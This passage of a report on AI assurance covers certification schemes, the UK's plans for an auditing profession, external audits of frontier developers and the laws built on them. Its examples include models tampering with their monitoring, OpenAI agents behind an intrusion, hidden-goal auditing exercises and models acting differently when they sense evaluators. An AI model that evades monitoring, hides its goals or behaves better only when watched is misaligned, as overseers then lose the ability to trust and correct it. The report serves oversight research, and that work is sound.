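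| **ISO/IEC 42001** | A company's management system met the requirements, within a stated scope | Whether any particular model is safe, or works | Three years, with yearly audits |
| **AIUC-1** | An agent had the required safeguards and went through a set of tests | Rare failures, and changes since the last test | One year, with tests every quarter |

### Who should certify AI auditors?

Nearly all the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted some form of certification or accreditation. They thought any one person was unlikely to be expert in the technical, legal and risk-management sides of the work, so they recommended teams. A personal credential can't show that a team covers all three areas, but accrediting the firm might, if the firm had to prove that it employs the right mix of people.

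The interviewees disagreed about who should do the certifying, and many proposed their own organisation. Most wanted a government or national accreditor to back the scheme, because without a body that everyone trusts, whoever moves first could shape the field to suit its own business. Groves and colleagues concluded that certification is "not a silver bullet", partly because clients can't tell a demanding certificate from an easy one. One interviewee said that some certificates "just look nice", while others imply real ability.

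The people with the strongest reputations may also not bother to apply. In a hypothetical field of 100 experienced auditors and 100 newcomers, ten of the experienced auditors get certified, because clients already trust the rest, and so do 60 of the newcomers. Newcomers then make up 60 of the 70 certified auditors, and a client who knew this would treat the certificate as a sign of inexperience. A scheme could avoid this problem if its founders persuaded well-known auditors to join early, or if large customers required certificates from everyone.

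Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, for example in technical testing, risk management and law, so that a lawyer wouldn't have to qualify in statistics. Higher levels could require audit experience. Holders would also have to requalify from time to time, as toxicologists on the British register do every five years. Separate tracks would make a certificate more informative, but buyers, who already struggle to understand a single logo, would have to learn what each track covered.

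Groves and colleagues acknowledge that fifteen interviews can't show how common any of these views is, and that several interviewees stood to gain from a certification scheme. The interviews are more persuasive on the weaknesses of certificates, because some of the criticism came from people who work in certification.

### Britain's plan for a profession

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. It could support certification or registration of the people who do the work, certification of the processes they use, or accreditation of the firms that employ them. It judged that starting with people had the greatest potential in the near term.

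The government objected to certifying processes because best practice was still emerging, so a certificate might imply agreement where there was none and make it harder for a firm to update its methods. It also worried about cost. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the expense. The government also thought that firms' services were too varied, and the available standards too few, for firms to be accredited.

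The objection about best practice also applies to people, because an examiner has to decide which methods a competent auditor would use. The roadmap partly concedes this, so it proposes starting with a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills. It also distinguishes certification, in which people gain and demonstrate knowledge of a subject, from registration, in which an authority judges a person's existing skills and experience against a professional standard. For AI auditors, registration might work better at first, since an assessor could review applicants' past audits before there is a settled syllabus.

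Fifteen months after the roadmap, Britain still has no scheme, but a consortium set up in June 2026 is at work. BCS lists UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the consortium's members. Their first-year tasks include the skills framework, the code of ethics and setting out what information auditors need from developers. The choice between certification and registration is still open, as is how far the profession should include companies' internal staff.

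The consortium's members know how certification schemes work, but some would also profit from one. BSI sells certificates, UKAS charges for accreditation, and BCS would be well placed to run a register. The Ada Lovelace Institute has less to gain, so its views deserve particular attention when the consortium decides how much certification the field needs.

Funding has been slow to arrive. The government had planned to open an £11 million innovation fund to applicants in spring 2026, but in late September techUK was still discussing what the fund should support "as it opens for applications". Since November 2026 the government's website has labelled the roadmap as a publication of the previous government, and the new government may have other priorities.

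Practitioners do seem to want credentials. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a BCS survey in which four in five members wanted recognised ethical training or certification. But people who have joined a professional body are more likely than others to value credentials, so the figure is weak evidence about AI evaluators outside BCS.

### Do certificates make anyone better?

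If certified companies have half as many accidents as their uncertified competitors, a buyer can use that fact whatever the reason, but a government considering compulsory certification needs to know the reason. If careful companies applied and careless ones didn't, forcing the careless ones to apply might achieve nothing.

Certification can mislead even the buyer. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Benjamin Edelman (2011) compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind, with other sites. In automated tests for such things as spam and unwanted software, about 5.4 per cent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the others. TRUSTe checked applicants only lightly, so dubious sites could easily get the seal, and they had more to gain from it than famous shops did. Sites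 with a seal from BBBOnline, a rival with stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than sites with no seal.

Edelman's comparison shows that a cheap and easy certificate can attract the wrong applicants, but not that the seal made websites worse. TRUSTe's later checks were also weak. In 2014 it settled a complaint from the US Federal Trade Commission, which found that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it advertised.

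Management standards have a better record, though much of the benefit seems to come from reassuring customers. Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, followed American factories for 11 years and found that they grew faster after certification. Improvements in how the factories ran did not explain this growth. The growth was larger where buyers found it harder to judge suppliers themselves, as one would expect if the certificate worked mainly as a signal.

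*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined how adopting ISO 9001 affects workers. It matched Californian companies that adopted the standard with similar companies that didn't, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales and workforces grew by roughly a tenth more. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The matching made the companies alike in size, industry and past growth, but it couldn't account for their plans to expand. A company that plans to expand may seek a certificate because its future customers require one, so certification may not explain all of the extra growth.

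The studies of Responsible Care, which found no clear benefit from certification, avoid some of this difficulty because every member had to get a certificate. Those certificates covered management practices, as ISO/IEC 42001 certificates do.

It is too early for a similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 because hardly any certificates have reached their first renewal. The early applicants are also unlikely to be typical. KPMG Canada (2026) sells advice on AI governance, and when it announced its own certificate in August, it said it could now share the experience with clients. A firm like this would probably have had good procedures without certification.

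Research on licensing gives a clearer idea of when formal requirements improve people's work. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) compared dental examinations of 464 new US Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with stricter or looser licensing of dentists. Dental prices were higher in the stricter states, but recruits from those states had no healthier teeth. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024), a study of an online marketplace for home repairs, found that customers considered prices and reviews but largely ignored licences. Stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, and customers were no more satisfied.

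Midwives are a counterexample. American states and cities began to require licences for them at different times between 1900 and 1940, so *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) could compare places that had just introduced a requirement with places that had not. It estimates that licensing cut maternal deaths by roughly 7 per cent.

One plausible explanation for the difference is that many early midwives lacked simple, teachable knowledge, such as how to prevent infection, whereas every American dentist already had years of training. AI auditing may have a few equivalents, such as checking that a test environment can't reach the internet, which would be easy to teach and examine. Requiring qualifications beyond such basics would make auditors scarcer and more expensive, with less reason to expect better audits.

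There is also some evidence on whether people should have to requalify. American specialists in internal medicine who first certified in 1990 or later have to renew their certificates, while those who certified earlier hold them for life. In a 2014 study in the medical journal JAMA, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues compared doctors who certified just before the change with those who certified just after it. All of them had passed the original exam, and which rule applied depended only on when they qualified, so selection matters much less here. The renewal requirement had no detectable effect on avoidable hospital admissions, though the cost of treating patients grew about 2.5 per cent less. Several of the researchers worked for the board that issues the certificates, which makes the finding on admissions more credible, since it went against their employer's interest.

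### How quickly a certificate ages

Medical knowledge changes more slowly than AI. Suppose a developer gets a three-year certificate on the day it releases a model, then releases another model every four months. Nine models, including the first, will come out before the certificate expires. If auditors do the original audit and return after 12 and 24 months, they will be there when three of the nine are current. The other six will be released and replaced between visits.

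Testers who return every three months, as AIUC-1 requires, see every model, but one released in month 4 goes untested until month 6 unless its release triggers a test. Slow approval makes the problem much worse. If certifying a model took as long as approval under the Common Criteria, the developer would have released one to three newer models by the time the certificate arrived.

Supporters of management standards reply that ISO/IEC 42001 isn't tied to any model. A company has to assess the risks of whatever it builds, and a visiting auditor can read the records of the six models that were released and replaced. The history of ISO 9001 supports them, because the edition that Wright (2026) announced in *ISO launches update to 9001 quality management standard* replaced one from 2015. The old requirements therefore lasted 11 years, long enough for 33 models at the same pace.

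The reply is right about the standard's requirements, but not about the procedures that companies write to meet them. A rule that a company must test a model's abilities before release was sensible in 2023 and still is. But in the summer of 2026, a company could have followed that rule carefully, used a harness that discarded the model's reasoning, and recorded a third of the score it would have got by changing two settings. A rule that staff must monitor AI systems under test is also still sensible. OpenAI monitored written reasoning in many of its training runs before July 2026, and an auditor who sampled those runs that spring might have approved its procedures, even though the hacking tests that went wrong had no such monitoring.

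A long-lived process standard therefore relies on the auditor to keep up with changes in what counts as good testing. Groves and colleagues quote an interviewee who wanted certification to be general enough to survive changes in the field but "precise enough that it actually has any meaning at all", though both requirements would be very hard to meet in a single document.

A certifier can keep a scheme current more easily by revising its parts at different rates. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit points out that a scheme can adapt at the level of the individual audit, the metrics or the whole design. A certifier could keep the management requirements unchanged for years and revise the list of tests every quarter, which is roughly how AIUC-1 works. With frequent revision, however, two agents certified six months apart may have met different requirements, and a small developer has to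 pay somebody to keep up with the changes.

Certifiers could also send an auditor within a month of a major release or an incident like the one at Hugging Face, rather than waiting for the next annual visit. Developers would have to report such events promptly. OpenAI took several days to discover that its own agents were behind the intrusion, so certifiers would also need the right to act on reports from victims and other outsiders.

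## External auditing of AI developers

Certifiers mostly check whether a company has suitable procedures, and they repeat the check on a schedule. An external auditor can start from a single claim, such as a developer's statement that its new model is safe to release, and look for evidence against it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for such audits. It proposes that outsiders use information the public can't see to verify frontier developers' claims about safety and security, and to judge their systems and practices against standards. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that could carry out these audits, so they have an interest in demand for such work.

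### From contract to report

Suppose the developer in the invented case hires an outside auditor before it releases its next model. They first agree on a contract that sets what the auditor will examine, what access the auditor will get and who may publish what. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate these contracts one at a time and keep them confidential. The developer has a lot of influence at this stage because it chooses the auditor and can propose a narrow scope. If the contract covers the public chatbot but leaves out an internal coding agent with far wider permissions, the auditor could do everything properly and still miss the main danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about a whole company after examining only one part. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*,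 New York City's legally required audits of hiring software appear to cover too little to change how employers behave.

The auditor also needs criteria. These can come from laws, international standards or the company's own safety framework, but there is no agreed, detailed set for frontier AI. An auditor who uses only the company's framework lets the company choose the standard it is judged by. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to write down what would count as a failure before they see any results. In the invented case, the auditor might decide in advance that any run in which the model switches off its logging counts against the company unless the auditor can reproduce an innocent cause. This would prevent either side from seeing two unexplained runs and then deciding that two was acceptable.

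Auditors can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model requests and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Grey-box access lies between the two. Auditors may also ask for logs, records of decisions, and versions of the model without safeguards, which show what could happen if the safeguards failed. A developer can weaken an audit without refusing access, sometimes unintentionally. It may limit how many requests the auditor can send, update the model during the tests, or switch to a weaker version when its servers are busy. Outside evaluators have rarely had more than a few weeks, and often only days. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

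During testing, the auditor repeats some of the developer's own tests, adds private ones, and checks that the model under test is the one customers will get. The contract should forbid the developer from training on the private tests. The auditor can also plant distinctive strings of text in the test material. If a later model can complete those strings, it was probably trained on that material.

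Interviews help the auditor find out whether staff follow the written procedures. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless as none to an auditor who can't talk to people. In the invented case, an evaluator might mention that the team had asked for another week, a request that no document records. The evaluator is less likely to mention it if the company chooses who attends the interview and sends a manager along.

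The company has a right of reply before the audit report is final. It can correct mistakes and supply evidence that the auditor missed, for example by showing that a faulty permission setting caused a strange run the auditor had called "unexplained". It might also press the auditor to soften wording that isn't wrong, such as by changing "unexplained" to "under investigation". Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to record the company's objections and the answers to them, and to send unresolved disputes to arbitration.

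The auditor's final report should state the audit's scope, anything the auditor left out and why, how much assurance the audit gives, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and what the company should fix. The company's board receives the full report, but the public may get only a summary, which gives the company a last chance to influence what is disclosed. For example, if a model tampered with its monitoring in two runs, the summary could truthfully report no evidence that it *reliably* does so and omit those runs. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that the auditor attest that the summary is fair.

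### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spends three weeks sending requests to a model can't support the same conclusions as one who spends a year inside the company that developed it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | A typical favourable conclusion |
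|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1: limited** | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company tells the auditor | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks |
| **AAL-2: moderate** | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | The samples are typical and the company isn't actively lying | The auditor repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
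| **AAL-3: high** | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, any relevant document or employee, continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| **AAL-4: very high** | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, with tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

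The level indicates how much confidence a reader can place in the auditor's conclusion. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Buyers could easily mistake the level for a rating of the company, just as people misread certificates.

In the invented case, an AAL-1 auditor would probably learn about the two unexplained runs only if the company included them in its documents. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the tests and read the record of who approved the release. An AAL-3 auditor would have had access to the monitoring data during the runs and could have reviewed the release decision before Thursday.

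In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year and wanted the leading companies to meet it. AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if companies, governments and donors soon invested heavily.

Much of the difficulty at the higher levels is in showing that nothing is missing. An auditor can check the documents a company provides and still not know whether others exist. Accounting for the company's computing power partly addresses this. If its chips could have done 100 units of work last year and its records account for 93, a secret training run can have used at most seven. The auditor then needs to know whether seven units are enough to train a dangerous model, and whether the count of chips is complete.

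### What outside evaluators have done

Until the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, but a few had more. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read an unredacted version of one safety document and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Outsiders also criticised drafts of OpenAI's risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture and no outside tests of a Chinese model before its release.

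Evaluators gained much closer access to AI companies in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

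OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research is to place six people in the company for four months. They will test four claims:

- Training did not reward the models for subverting their developers.
- Demanding tests do not draw out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them.
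- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. The other two agreements are with Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

These arrangements don't exactly match any one assurance level. Apollo's evaluators get the months of time and some of the internal material that AAL-2 requires, but their four claims cover only part of what could go wrong at OpenAI. A description of the evaluators' access and scope would be more informative than a single assurance level.

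OpenAI describes its agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord, and Anthropic also mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. But no company appears to have published a completed audit under the accord by early December. Apollo's four months would run until mid-March 2027 if its team started when OpenAI signed.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to organise audits comes from environmental audits of factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier plants to submit one every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits a year and reported to the regulator. The rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their approval every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate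 reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and most paid less than the measurements should have cost, so some auditors had probably not taken them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions and randomly chose half of them for four changes:

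1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Each reading had a 20 per cent chance of a recheck. Independent technicians arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the rechecks showed them to be.

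Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which kept the plant out of trouble and looked less suspicious than a very clean result. The four changes cut the share of false reports by 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

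Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports for the two groups of plants. The same people were therefore more honest when the plant didn't choose or pay them. Gujarat's regulator had already approved the auditors, but this did not keep them honest, which weakens the case for relying mainly on certifying individual auditors to make AI audits reliable.

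The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the group got all four at once. A separate, non-randomized comparison suggests that the accuracy payments helped on their own. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

A technician can check an audit by measuring a chimney's smoke again, but two competent evaluators may get different scores from the same AI model because they set up the test differently. Rechecks would work best for narrow tests on a stored copy of the model with a fixed set-up, and would be much less useful for judging whether a company listens to its safety staff.

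Random assignment also needs many similar clients and many interchangeable auditors. Only six companies signed the accord, and few groups can test a frontier model well. Random assignment might send specialists in biological weapons to examine how a company monitors its training runs.

Paying AI evaluators independently would remove only part of their dependence on a company, because they also need the company's permission to see its next model. Even if a charity paid METR's entire bill, METR would still have a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. To copy the Gujarat arrangement, somebody would have to guarantee access as well as fees.

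Gujarat's regulator could fine a plant, close it or cut off its water and electricity. It reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit, which probably explains why those plants cut their pollution the most. An honest report on an AI developer might change nothing if nobody has to act on it.

### What a pass tells a buyer

How much a buyer can rely on a pass depends on how strict the auditor is. Suppose that 80 out of 100 developers are sound, meaning that their safeguards work as claimed, and that auditors correctly pass 95 per cent of them, or 76. If strict auditors also pass 20 per cent of the 20 unsound developers, another four get through, and a buyer can be 95 per cent confident that a developer that passed is sound (76 out of 80). If lenient auditors pass 60 per cent of the unsound developers, 12 get through, and the buyer should be only 86 per cent confident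 (76 out of 88).

A buyer who knew nothing about the audits could already have been 80 per cent confident. The strict audit therefore adds 15 percentage points and the lenient one only six, though the two certificates might look identical. The general rule is

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of sound developers that pass / share of unsound developers that pass)

Before the audit, the odds that a developer is sound are 80 to 20, or 4. A pass from the strict auditors multiplies these odds by 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75, to 19. A pass from the lenient auditors multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6, to about 6.3. If only half of the developers were sound to begin with, a strict pass would justify 83 per cent confidence that a developer is sound, and a lenient pass 61 per cent.

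Hiring two lenient auditors is a poor substitute for hiring a strict one. In the first example, a pass from both would give 91 per cent confidence if they made their mistakes independently. The true figure would probably be lower, because auditors who read the same documents and interview the same staff are likely to share some mistakes.

Nobody knows these rates for real AI audits, and we can't get them from the Gujarat figures, because the 29 per cent was a share of all audits, whereas the calculation requires the share of *unsound* developers that pass. Researchers could estimate that share by giving auditors models with known faults. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar exercise, in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth,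 which could only send it requests, failed. Four teams are too few to give a rate, but the result suggests that deeper access makes an auditor less likely to pass an unsound model.

### Who should pay

Brundage and colleagues accept that developers often pay their evaluators today, but want rules to limit the resulting conflicts of interest. They say the fee must not depend on the findings, and a lead auditor must not own shares in the developer. Accounting rules treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once one client supplies more than about 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An evaluator whose only clients were the six accord signatories couldn't meet that limit, because even six equal clients would each supply almost 17 per cent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could take on other work.

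AI auditors could also face the race to the bottom that threatens certifiers. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues for rules under the accord that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The writer has a business interest in such rules, but there is a precedent for this kind of undercutting in Gujarat, where prices had fallen below the cost of an honest audit.

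Anthropic is paying Accenture, a large consulting firm, to evaluate its models and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic announced this while writing that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it may have reasons beyond its evaluation fees to keep a leading developer's goodwill.

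Auditors' fees could instead come from large customers, insurers, an industry levy or a pool run by a regulator. Insurers are an appealing choice because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, but an insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million has little reason to care whether an accident costs $200 million or $20 billion. AI safety practitioners worry most about the largest accidents. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on which system would work best and recommended none. They wanted progress by the end of 2026, and in September Anthropic wrote that there was still no settled system.

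### Evaluators inside the companies

Secrecy is the hardest problem for an outside auditor. Some of it is legitimate, because attackers and competitors could use a full report. Auditors in other industries read confidential material in guarded rooms or on the client's own computers. Software can also let an auditor and a developer run a test without seeing each other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried such software, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

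A more ambitious approach is to embed evaluators inside the developer, with access comparable to an employee's. They can then follow a model through training and question the people who make decisions about it. In the hypothetical case, they might have heard about the two strange runs at the team's morning meeting. If their agreement allows it, they can also report an incident without waiting for the company to announce it.

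Evaluators who share an office with the people they judge may become reluctant to criticise them. Chiodo told Krywko that such evaluators get a badge and a desk and go to Friday staff drinks, until the staff are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Replacing evaluators regularly would help a little, but Gujarat limited auditors to three years with the same plant and still got false reports. It may be better for the evaluators' colleagues outside the company to check the evidence and write the conclusions, at least for the most important findings.

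Companies also control part of what embedded evaluators can publish. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. It can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

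That last rule weakens interviews, which are among the main reasons for an auditor to be inside the company. If an employee told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, Apollo would need a document or OpenAI's cooperation to publish the claim. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken memories, but an auditor could deal with those by reporting what several employees said and how the company replied.

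Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This seems too strict, because no company should publish working instructions for attacking its own systems. The important question is who decides whether a redaction is fair, and METR's review of Anthropic's redactions offers a model for this.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's four agreements but argues that they fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, which was embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI instead gives each group the material its assessment needs. The four groups also have different jobs. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to ordinary contract work. Such work may well make the models safer, but the public can't rely on it as it could on an audit.

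An evaluator's position inside the company may affect the model's behaviour. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same task but varied the identity of the person assigning it. When that person was identified as an AI company's employee, the models' answers tended to be more cautious. The effects were small on average, but older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, which newer ones no longer do. An evaluator who works through a company account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than customers do. Chiodo suggests sampling the model's work when it doesn't think it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that such samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

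### Too few evaluators

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. They put Apollo's staff at 15 to 20 and METR's at 21 to 50. If Apollo hasn't grown much since, the six people it is placing at OpenAI are about a third of its staff. Teams of that size at all six accord signatories would need 36 people, about as many as the two groups employed together on the lower estimates. Chiodo sets a more demanding standard, requiring an audit team to have someone to match every role in the team that built the model.

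Evaluators are also short of computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that rising costs and the speed of development were putting pressure on evaluators just as models became harder to measure. A developer can supply the computing power, but this makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for parts of an audit, so that no single organisation needs experts in everything. They also suggest training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. Both ideas are sensible, though each has a drawback. When several organisations share an audit, each may assume that another has checked the difficult part, so the lead auditor has to take responsibility for the whole audit. Academics would need practice on frontier models before anyone relied on their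 judgement, and only the companies developing those models can provide that practice.

Accenture's money could expand the field faster than either idea, but a large firm can hire people much more quickly than it can train them to question convenient results. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

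### When the model changes after the audit

Audit reports, like certificates, go out of date when a developer releases a new model. They can also go out of date between releases, because developers often change filters, instructions and tools. Suppose a company changes its system once a week, and each change has a 5 per cent chance of undermining the auditor's conclusion. After six months, the chance that the conclusion still holds is about 26 per cent (0.95²⁶).

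Brundage and colleagues want each report to state which version, safeguards and uses it covers, and to lapse if any of them changes materially. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A major training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor continuously for smaller changes.

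Having audit reports lapse when a system changes would keep them more current, but nobody has agreed how large the change has to be. Auditors would spend their time renewing old conclusions if every new filter counted. But if only a new model counted, a company could give an approved model control of a browser and keep its favourable report. Automatic monitoring can detect that a model's answers have changed, but somebody must still judge whether the change is dangerous.

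Embedded evaluators could help because they may learn about a change before it reaches customers. Their contracts would have to let them publish conclusions and publicly withdraw them. Otherwise a company could keep advertising a favourable report that the evaluators no longer believed.

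## How laws build on professional norms and private auditors

Embedded evaluators have only the rights that a company grants them by contract, and the company can let the contract lapse. Laws can make those rights harder to withdraw. Because lawmakers know less about testing AI than practitioners do, they have mostly built on existing professional and company practices. Courts can judge a company by the customs of its industry, statutes can hold it to its own safety plan, and the state can approve private auditors to do much of the checking.

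### Custom in negligence cases

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and harms someone as a result. Courts often judge what was reasonable by what others in the same business do. A developer that skipped a precaution all its competitors take would have trouble defending itself, even if no statute required it.

Following custom is not a complete defence, however. In the leading American case, the T.J. Hooper and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting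 a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required.

In a later case, Hand gave a rough formula for that decision. In its modern form, a company should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the amount by which it lowers the probability of an accident, and *L* the loss an accident would cause. Suppose that live monitoring of a set of hacking tests costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a $50 million break-in from 2 to 1 per cent. The monitoring saves an expected $500,000, so a court could find a developer negligent for leaving it out even if no other developer monitored its tests. In a real case, the two sides would argue mostly about *P*, which nobody can yet estimate well for AI.

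Courts have traditionally deferred more to doctors than to others, and doctors who followed accepted medical practice usually win malpractice cases. AI evaluators are unlikely to get the same deference, because they have no organised profession and disagree about basic methods.

A written norm makes custom easier to prove. A lawyer could show a jury the STREAM reporting standard and ask why a developer's report left out half of what the standard requires. But this could discourage companies from endorsing a demanding code, because each promise they broke might become evidence against them.

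Lawsuits are also slow, and they usually start after the harm. The class action over the Hugging Face intrusion relies on a statute about computer access, so it may never establish what reasonable care means in AI testing.

### Laws that hold companies to their own safety plans

A statute can impose duties before anyone is hurt. By 2025 the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks, and documents describing each new model and its test results. California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made both compulsory from January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

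The European Union took a similar approach through a code of practice, published in July 2025. The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and a company can sign the code to show that it meets them. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

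| Company habit | What SB 53 added | What the EU code added |
|---|---|---|
| **Publishing a safety framework** | A duty to follow it, review it yearly and explain important changes | Four risks that every framework must cover, and a copy for the EU's AI Office |
| **Describing new models at release** | A public report before or at release | A fuller report to the AI Office, including how the company intends the model to behave |
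| **Inviting outside testers when convenient** | Disclosure of how far outsiders were involved | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions |
| **Disclosing accidents by choice** | A report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **No penalty for a broken promise** | Up to $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

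The code's description of intended behaviour comes from another company practice, publishing a "model specification", which GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) page lists among the signatories' commitments. The four risks are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They largely match the lists in companies' frameworks, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its list.

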